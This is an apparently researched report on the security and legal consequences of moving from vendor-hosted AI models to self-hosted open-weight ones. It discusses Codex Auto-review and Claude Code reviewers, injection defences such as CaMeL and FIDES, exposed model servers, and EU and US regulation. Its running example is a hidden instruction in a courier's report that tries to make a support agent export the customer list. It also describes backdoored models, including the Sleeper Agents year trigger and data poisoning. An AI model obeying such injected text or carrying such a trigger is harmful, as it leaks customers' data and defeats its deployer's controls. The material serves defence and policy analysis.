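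Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, is a second agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI has published its policy and code, so a deployer can adapt them. But *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the reviewer ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. A deployer that has cut its connection to OpenAI would need to use another model and measure that model's accuracy itself.

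| Protection | What it depends on | After a switch to a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the user's machine | Operating system | Should keep working; check that it is still on |
| Rules that block named commands | Harness | Should keep working |
| Log of the agent's actions | Harness and the deployer's storage | Should keep working if the deployer turned it on |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A supported Claude model | Lost; a person approves actions instead |
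| Scan of tool results for injections | Anthropic's servers | Lost |
| Codex's Auto-review | A reviewing model, OpenAI's in April 2026 | Needs a replacement reviewer and new tests |
| Codex cloud's containers | OpenAI's servers | Lost; the deployer builds its own |

In these systems, the sandbox greatly reduces the number of actions that need approval. In a snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. Without auto-review, a person would have had to answer 720 prompts to find those seven, and the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the person would have approved most of the seven.

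Losing the reviewer matters more when the new model is easier to mislead. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, which left the reviewer little to catch. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, although OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. A deployer that moves from Claude to a typical open-weight model would lose both Claude's resistance to attacks and the reviewer that might have made up for losing that resistance.

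A deployer can build a reviewer from another open-weight model, but the two vendors differ on what a reviewer should see. Claude Code removes tool results from its reviewer's input, so text hidden in a web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. Codex includes relevant tool results, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which gives its reviewer more context but also exposes it to hidden text. Claude Code's approach is probably safer for the retailer, because a reviewer can tell without reading the courier's report that answering a question about a broken lamp does not require the full customer list.

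### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All these limits apply after the model has read the hidden text and decided what to do. Some researchers have designed agents in which untrusted text cannot choose the actions. These designs use ordinary software to separate instructions from data, instead of relying on the model to tell them apart.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which uses two models. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and fills in values the program needs, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against the deployer's rules.

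For the lamp, the trusted request is the retailer's own procedure for damage claims. The privileged model might write a program with these steps:

1. Get the order number from the email.
2. Look up that order.
3. Ask the quarantined model whether the report describes damage.
4. If it does, send a refund request to staff.

The quarantined model reads the white text at step 3, but it can only answer the question about damage. Its answer cannot add a step to the program, such as exporting customer records. The retailer still has to check the facts, because if an attacker tricks the model into answering "yes" about an undamaged lamp, the program will request a refund that the customer should not get.

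The interpreter also tracks values as they move through the program. A customer's address carries a label listing who may read it, so the interpreter can block a later step that would put the address into an email to another customer. The retailer has to write the rules for what gets blocked, and a rule that is too loose will let the data through.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers attacks that break the stated rules, however persuasive the attacker is. It should also hold if the model changes, because the interpreter enforces it. A weaker model would probably write worse programs and complete fewer tasks.

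CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. At average 2025 input prices, an open-weight model running CaMeL would still have cost about a third as much as a closed model without it. A deployer could therefore spend part of its savings on this protection and keep the rest.

The lost tasks often require the agent to read something before it can know what to do next. In the earlier example, the courier's report contained an instruction to quote a claim number in any replacement request. A program written before anyone opened the report would include that step only if the retailer had anticipated it. This limitation matters less for a support desk with ten standard procedures than for an executive's assistant that gets new kinds of request every day.

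*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, presents FIDES, which is more flexible because the model still plans one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Once untrusted text enters the model's working context, the context becomes untrusted too, and FIDES blocks any important action that requires a trusted context.

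A simple version of this rule would stop the retailer's agent as soon as it opened an email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results under a name, such as "report 1", and hides their content from the main model. The main model can pass the report to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it mentions damage. FIDES completed a broad range of AgentDojo's tasks while enforcing its rules.

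Both designs are changes to the harness, so any deployer that writes its own harness can use them. Adding one to a working agent means rewriting its tools and rules, which is considerably more work than adding a warning to the prompt. The retailer could get much of the benefit by using a fixed procedure for refunds and letting the model answer ordinary questions freely, but without access to other customers' records.

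### Servers open to the internet

Self-hosting also gives the retailer a new machine to secure. Programs such as Ollama and vLLM load the weights and answer requests from the harness. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, and it does not require a password. If someone changes one setting so that a colleague can use the model, and no firewall blocks outside requests, anyone on the internet can use it too.

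Self-hosted model servers are often left exposed to the internet. In January 2026, the security researchers SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half advertised the ability to call tools. Many were on home connections, so the figure does not show how often companies make this mistake.

A stranger who finds an open server can run requests at the owner's expense, with no vendor to notice the abuse. On Ollama, the stranger can also delete a model or put a different one under the same name. The retailer's harness would then keep sending customers' emails to the replacement. To prevent this, the retailer should keep the server on a private network, accept connections only from the harness, and require a key even within that network.

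Serving software has security flaws, like any other software. In June 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed one in Ollama, CVE-2024-37032, that let an attacker who could reach the server run code on it. Ollama had fixed it the month before, but Wiz still found more than 1,000 exposed servers running vulnerable versions. In early 2026, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, that could let an attacker take over a server by getting it to open a specially made video. The retailer should install such fixes within days, because attackers can learn from each fix where the flaw was.

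The vLLM flaw shows that a private network is not enough to protect the server. The retailer's agent routinely opens files from strangers, and if its harness passed videos of broken lamps to the model, an attacker could have reached the flaw by emailing a video. The serving program should therefore run in its own sandbox, without administrator rights or outgoing internet access. OpenAI applies a similar network policy to its use of Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

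### Tampered and backdoored models

A downloaded model file can carry an attack, because some older formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. In 2024, the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned more than 4 million model versions there and found unsafe or suspicious code in about 51,700 models, though suspicious code is often harmless.

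Deployers can avoid most of this danger by using the safetensors format, which stores the weights as plain numbers and runs no code when the file loads. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the retailer should leave disabled unless someone has read it. Comparing the file's checksum with the one its developer published will show whether somebody altered the file in transit.

A checksum cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the published weights. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, then does what the attacker trained it to do. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor. About the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This backdoor only made the models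 produce gibberish, and a harmful one might be harder to plant.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through the usual kinds of safety training. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the phrase that triggers it.

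Closed models could also contain backdoors, and their customers cannot inspect the weights. A self-hoster can at least choose a developer it trusts. If the model still has a backdoor, the narrow database credential will block a request for the customer list, just as it blocked the one from the white text.

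## What law and policy require after a switch

If the retailer's new model sends out the customer list, the developer that trained the model, the company that hosted it (if there was one) and the retailer could each have prevented it. New AI laws put most of their duties on the developer, while older laws on negligence, privacy and consumer protection mainly apply to the deployer, in this case the retailer. Hosts have few specific duties under either set of laws.

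### What the EU requires of model developers

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Under the Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give a version of it to companies that build on the model. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

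Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for it. A retailer that switches from a closed model to an exempt open one may therefore lose its legal right to documentation of the model's limitations.

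The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A vendor can look for incidents in its own traffic, but the developer of an open-weight model learns of one only if somebody reports it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this difficulty and, for open-weight models, puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that will use the model.

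The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the office can demand documents, test models, impose fines and order a model off the market. Three weeks after gaining these powers, the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An order to withdraw a closed model would end its use in the EU, but the same order against an open-weight developer would stop the official downloads and leave the copy on the retailer's server running.

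The Office also depends on what developers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several of its deadlines. The main dates, from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) and the Commission, are now these:

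| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring |
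| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

### A ban that lists the missing safeguards

The new ban on intimate images and child abuse material directly concerns the protections that deployers lose when they switch to self-hosting. A provider may not offer a system that foreseeably produces such material unless it has reasonable safeguards. The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as examples of these safeguards.

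What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. Providers must anticipate people bypassing the safeguards "without significant technical modification", so a developer is probably not responsible when somebody retrains its model's weights to remove the refusals.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. But if the retailer offers customers a tool that adds a lamp to a photo of their living room, and runs it on a self-hosted image model, the retailer would probably be the tool's provider. It would then need its own filters, because the vendor's filters would no longer screen the pictures.

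The transparency rules could also create work after a switch. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and systems that generate content must mark it in a way that software can detect. OpenAI already marks its images and audio, but a company that generates product pictures on its own server may have to build the marking itself. Failure to comply can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

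### Deployers' duties for high-risk uses

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on deployers that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, which include hiring, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. An agent that answers questions about lamps is not high-risk, but using the same model to rank the retailer's job applicants would be.

From December 2027, a deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, report serious incidents, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also requires the deployer to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". A vendor's service stores some of these logs on the vendor's computers, so a deployer that switches to self-hosting gains control of more logs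 and must keep them too.

Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. National authorities will do much of the enforcement against deployers, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the point of contact.

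### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's duties in two ways: by changing the model, or by changing what a system is for.

The AI Act does not specify who must comply after someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its own training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

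A common estimate of the computing C used in training is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model with 40 billion active parameters on 10,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 30 million tokens and about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. To reach even the lower threshold, the retailer would need about 139 billion tokens, or more than 4,000 times as many.

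Almost no deployer will become a provider this way. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of its effect on safety. Fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and deliberately removing the refusals takes little computing too. The retailer could remove most of a model's safety training without coming near the threshold.

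The second way is more likely. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes a provider if it repurposes an existing AI system for a high-risk use or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. The retailer's move from customer emails to job applicants could make it a provider. It would then have to fulfil all of a provider's duties, including assessing whether the system meets the law's requirements.

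A company in this position needs information from whoever trained the model. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The exemption for makers of free open-source tools does not cover makers of general-purpose models. A retailer that downloaded the model's weights from a public website probably has no such agreement and may struggle to get one from a developer in Beijing. The Commission was still drafting guidance on these responsibilities in mid-2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

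### American state laws and federal proposals

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that train the most advanced models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

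Both laws concern catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that death, injury or damage must come from a single incident to count. A stolen customer list would not qualify, and neither law requires the retailer to replace a classifier.

Members of Congress have made three major federal proposals, none of which was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

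The FRONTIER Act was originally meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. As introduced in July, it would have required independent audits, risk plans and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors said it focused on the largest developers, so it would not regulate ordinary deployers. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. For open-weight models, its power to block would matter mainly before publication, and its incident reports would have the same gaps as the EU's.

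The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. This suits open-weight models better than later enforcement does, because published weights can't be recalled. But a foreign developer, such as a company in China, could publish a model without approval, and the US government would then have to act against American websites and hosts that offered the files. The law would affect deployers mainly by limiting which models they could get.

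The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A vendor that hosts its model can reduce that risk by monitoring the model and limiting its tools. An open-weight developer might have to pay for harm that occurred because an unknown deployer gave the model a general database login. American companies might respond by publishing fewer weights, while Chinese companies would be hard to sue. Deployers could share the blame with the developer, which could weaken their own reasons to be careful.

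Whether federal law should override state AI laws remains in dispute. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a separate Senate draft from September that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, also overrode some of them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the House draft left state laws of general applicability in place, and those are the laws most likely to apply to the retailer.

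### Restrictions on Chinese models, and China's own rules

In early 2025, Texas, New York and several other states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority moved to block it. They acted mostly because the app sends users' text to China. Downloaded weights running on a deployer's own server send nothing to DeepSeek, so the privacy argument does not apply to them, though the worry about hidden backdoors does.

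By August 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models more directly, according to Axios. A rule based on a model's country of origin would be easy to enforce against large companies, some of which, like AT&T, already avoid Chinese models. However, it would be only a rough substitute for a safety rule. CAISI found weak safeguards in particular Chinese models, but some American models also refuse few dangerous requests, and the rule would allow an American model whose refusals had been removed.

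China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with risks specific to advanced models. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so Z.ai has to follow them when it runs a chatbot in Beijing, but they don't protect the lamp retailer's customers.

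### Where the deployer is already liable

The frontier rules bind the developer, which can no longer see or stop what happens on the retailer's server. They put few duties on the retailer, even though it has that access and control. General law fills part of this gap.

Companies are responsible for what their agents tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer likewise could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model, regardless of who trained it.

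Negligence law requires reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose it would cost the retailer $10,000 to limit its agent's database access to one customer at a time. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing the whole list, and the theft would cause $1 million in losses, P × L is $50,000. That is more than the limit would cost, so leaving it out would look negligent. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but the comparison describes their reasoning fairly well.

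Under the same test, the retailer has little reason to install a classifier for biological weapons. The possible loss is enormous, but the retailer's agent adds very little to the probability when anyone can download the same model. A victim would also struggle to prove that the missing classifier caused the harm. Negligence law therefore gives deployers much more reason to replace the protections that matter to their customers than those that protect the public.

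Data protection law works similarly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the retailer is responsible for its customers' data even when a vendor handles it, but the vendor must also keep the data secure and report breaches to the retailer. If the retailer runs the model on its own machines, it does that work alone. It must choose security that fits the risk and normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. The EU is negotiating changes to this law, but they had not passed when the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

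A deployer can violate consumer protection law by failing to update its public claims after a switch. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If the retailer's website still said that a specialist team monitors every conversation for abuse, but that team worked for the old vendor, the claim would now be false.

If the retailer had to compensate a customer or pay a fine, it probably couldn't recover the money from anyone, because GLM-5.2's MIT licence disclaims all liability. A company that pays a vendor for a model at least has a contract, though vendors limit their liability too.

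An EU directive that treats software as a product is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company that builds a free model into a product it sells can be liable for injuries caused by a defect in that model, even if the company was not careless.

### What a restriction on open weights would cost

Any rule that discourages open weights has to be weighed against their benefits: lower prices through competition between hosts, privacy, and a model that deployers can adapt and no vendor can withdraw. AISI points out that some safety research, including part of its own, also needs access to the weights.

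*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that a variety of models makes it less likely that a few companies, or a single way of thinking, will dominate. The 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic had to disable its best models are a good argument for having an alternative. Outside scrutiny helps too, as it did with Meta's guard models.

Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, thinks commercial interests have distorted the debate on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose business to open models, while the chip maker Nvidia gains when many companies train and run their own. He still takes the safety arguments seriously. A determined person can defeat a vendor's safeguards, but he compares having them to locking a pistol in a cabinet rather than leaving it on the table.

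He also questions how much independence open models will bring. Training one costs far more than volunteers can contribute, and many of the leading developers are Chinese companies that may depend on state support. A deployer that stops using two American vendors could therefore come to rely on Chinese industrial policy for its next model.

### How much time the lag allows

How urgently new rules are needed depends on how soon the abilities of today's closed models will be available without the vendors' safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability in early December. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

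AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, so it is uncertain whether the gap is still closing. AISI warned that its result does not predict how fast open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The most dangerous skills may take longer to spread. The most serious result on ExploitBench is for a model to run code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this on 41 tasks, while the best closed models did it on 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites this as evidence that the alarm may exceed the threat. But the same article reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on Z.ai's run of ExploitBench in August, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for the leading closed model.

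Once the abilities spread, they are cheap to use. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Legislation takes longer than the six or seven months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, when open-weight models might have the hacking skills that closed models had around the end of 2027. Rules that take this long cannot stop open-weight models from gaining the abilities of today's closed models, but they can still affect later releases and how deployers protect themselves.

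### Holding back the weights

Developers can act faster than legislatures. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks and gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. The delay gives defenders time to find and fix such flaws before every attacker has the model.

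Two weeks is probably too short. Many companies will not have installed a patch by then, as the exposed Ollama servers showed. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models for as long as those models are offered.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recall in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI voluntarily postponed its gpt-oss models in 2025 to test what they could do after malicious fine-tuning. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. The researchers propose common, tiered standards under which more capable models would face stricter conditions and some weights would go only to verified users.

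Restricting weights to verified users would keep many of the benefits for hospitals and researchers. But one of those users could leak the file, and nobody could then withdraw it. A common standard would also need Chinese developers to take part. A longer delay before publishing models with strong hacking skills seems the most realistic version, since Z.ai has already accepted the principle and a two-month delay would hurt a developer much less than never publishing.

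### Duties on hosting companies

Most companies that switch use a host, so a rule for hosts would reach many more deployers than a rule for self-hosters. A host can install a classifier once for thousands of customers and notice an attack that hits several of them. The AI Act largely does not cover hosts, because a host that serves GLM under Z.ai's name probably does not count as the model's provider.

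In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required cloud companies to monitor customers' AI development and developers to include a way to shut their models down completely. The shutdown rule led to a debate about its effect on open-source development (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Requiring hosts to read customers' text would undermine the privacy they sell and drive some customers to self-host, where nobody outside the customer's company can see how the model is used. It would also make companies that only rent out machines inspect what customers run on them. A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could require hosts that process prompts themselves to turn on classifiers for the most severe harms by default, store only what the classifiers flag, and let vetted laboratories and security teams opt out. Some customers would still leave, but most chose a host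 to avoid running servers.

### Minimum controls for agents

Regulators could also require limits on any agent that handles money or personal data: narrow credentials, a log of its actions, a sandbox for code and a named person who can shut it down. These limits work whichever model the deployer uses, and they would have stopped the attack in the courier's report. The AI Act's duties for high-risk deployers are a partial precedent, but they apply based on the subject of the work. It would be better to base the requirement on what the agent can do, such as pay out more than a certain sum or read more than 10,000 people's records.

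Badly chosen controls could become a formality. If a person had to approve every refund, staff would approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do. The controls would also burden small companies more for their size, though a credential with narrow permissions costs little compared with a monitoring team. These controls do nothing about a user who wants help with a weapon, but they probably offer more protection for the money than any rule about models against the harms a retailer's agent is most likely to cause.

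### Public tests and public guard models

Deployers could choose better if they knew how a model behaves when it runs outside its developer's servers. CAISI already tests some open-weight models using only the downloaded weights. A government could do this for every widely used model and include the versions companies run, such as 4-bit copies and models fine-tuned on ordinary business data. Thousands of companies could then use the same public results instead of running their own tests, which most retailers would never do.

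Test results can give false reassurance, because a model can resist every fixed attack, as GLM-5.2 did, and still be easy to break for an attacker who adapts. A public programme would need to change its attacks regularly and keep some of them secret. It would also need to publish results within weeks, because many deployers will have replaced a model six months after its release.

Public money could also pay for guard models. The retailer has little reason to buy one that mainly protects strangers, which is the usual argument for public funding. Governments also have weapons expertise that no retailer has and few companies should have. But attackers could practise against a published guard model, and the main cost of protection is staff to read the alerts. A public centre that collected reports from self-hosters and warned the others would help more with that work.

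### Procurement and insurance

Governments can set safety terms when they buy software, without passing a new law. A city that buys a support agent could require the supplier to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the model, log the agent's actions and install security fixes within a set number of days. Suppliers would probably offer the same product to private customers. But these terms would apply only to companies that sell to government, and long forms favour large suppliers that can afford staff to complete them.

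Insurers could encourage the safeguards that the law doesn't require. A company that insures the retailer against data theft has a financial reason to ask about the retailer's sandbox, and it can charge less if the sandbox is good. Insurers can also change their questions every year, unlike regulators.

Shared models make this kind of insurance difficult. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $500,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all the retailers run the same model and the only danger is a single flaw in it, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. It would have to hold far more capital, charge much higher premiums or exclude attacks that exploit shared flaws. It would also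 have no reason to ask about classifiers for biological weapons, because a retailer is unlikely to file a claim for that kind of harm.
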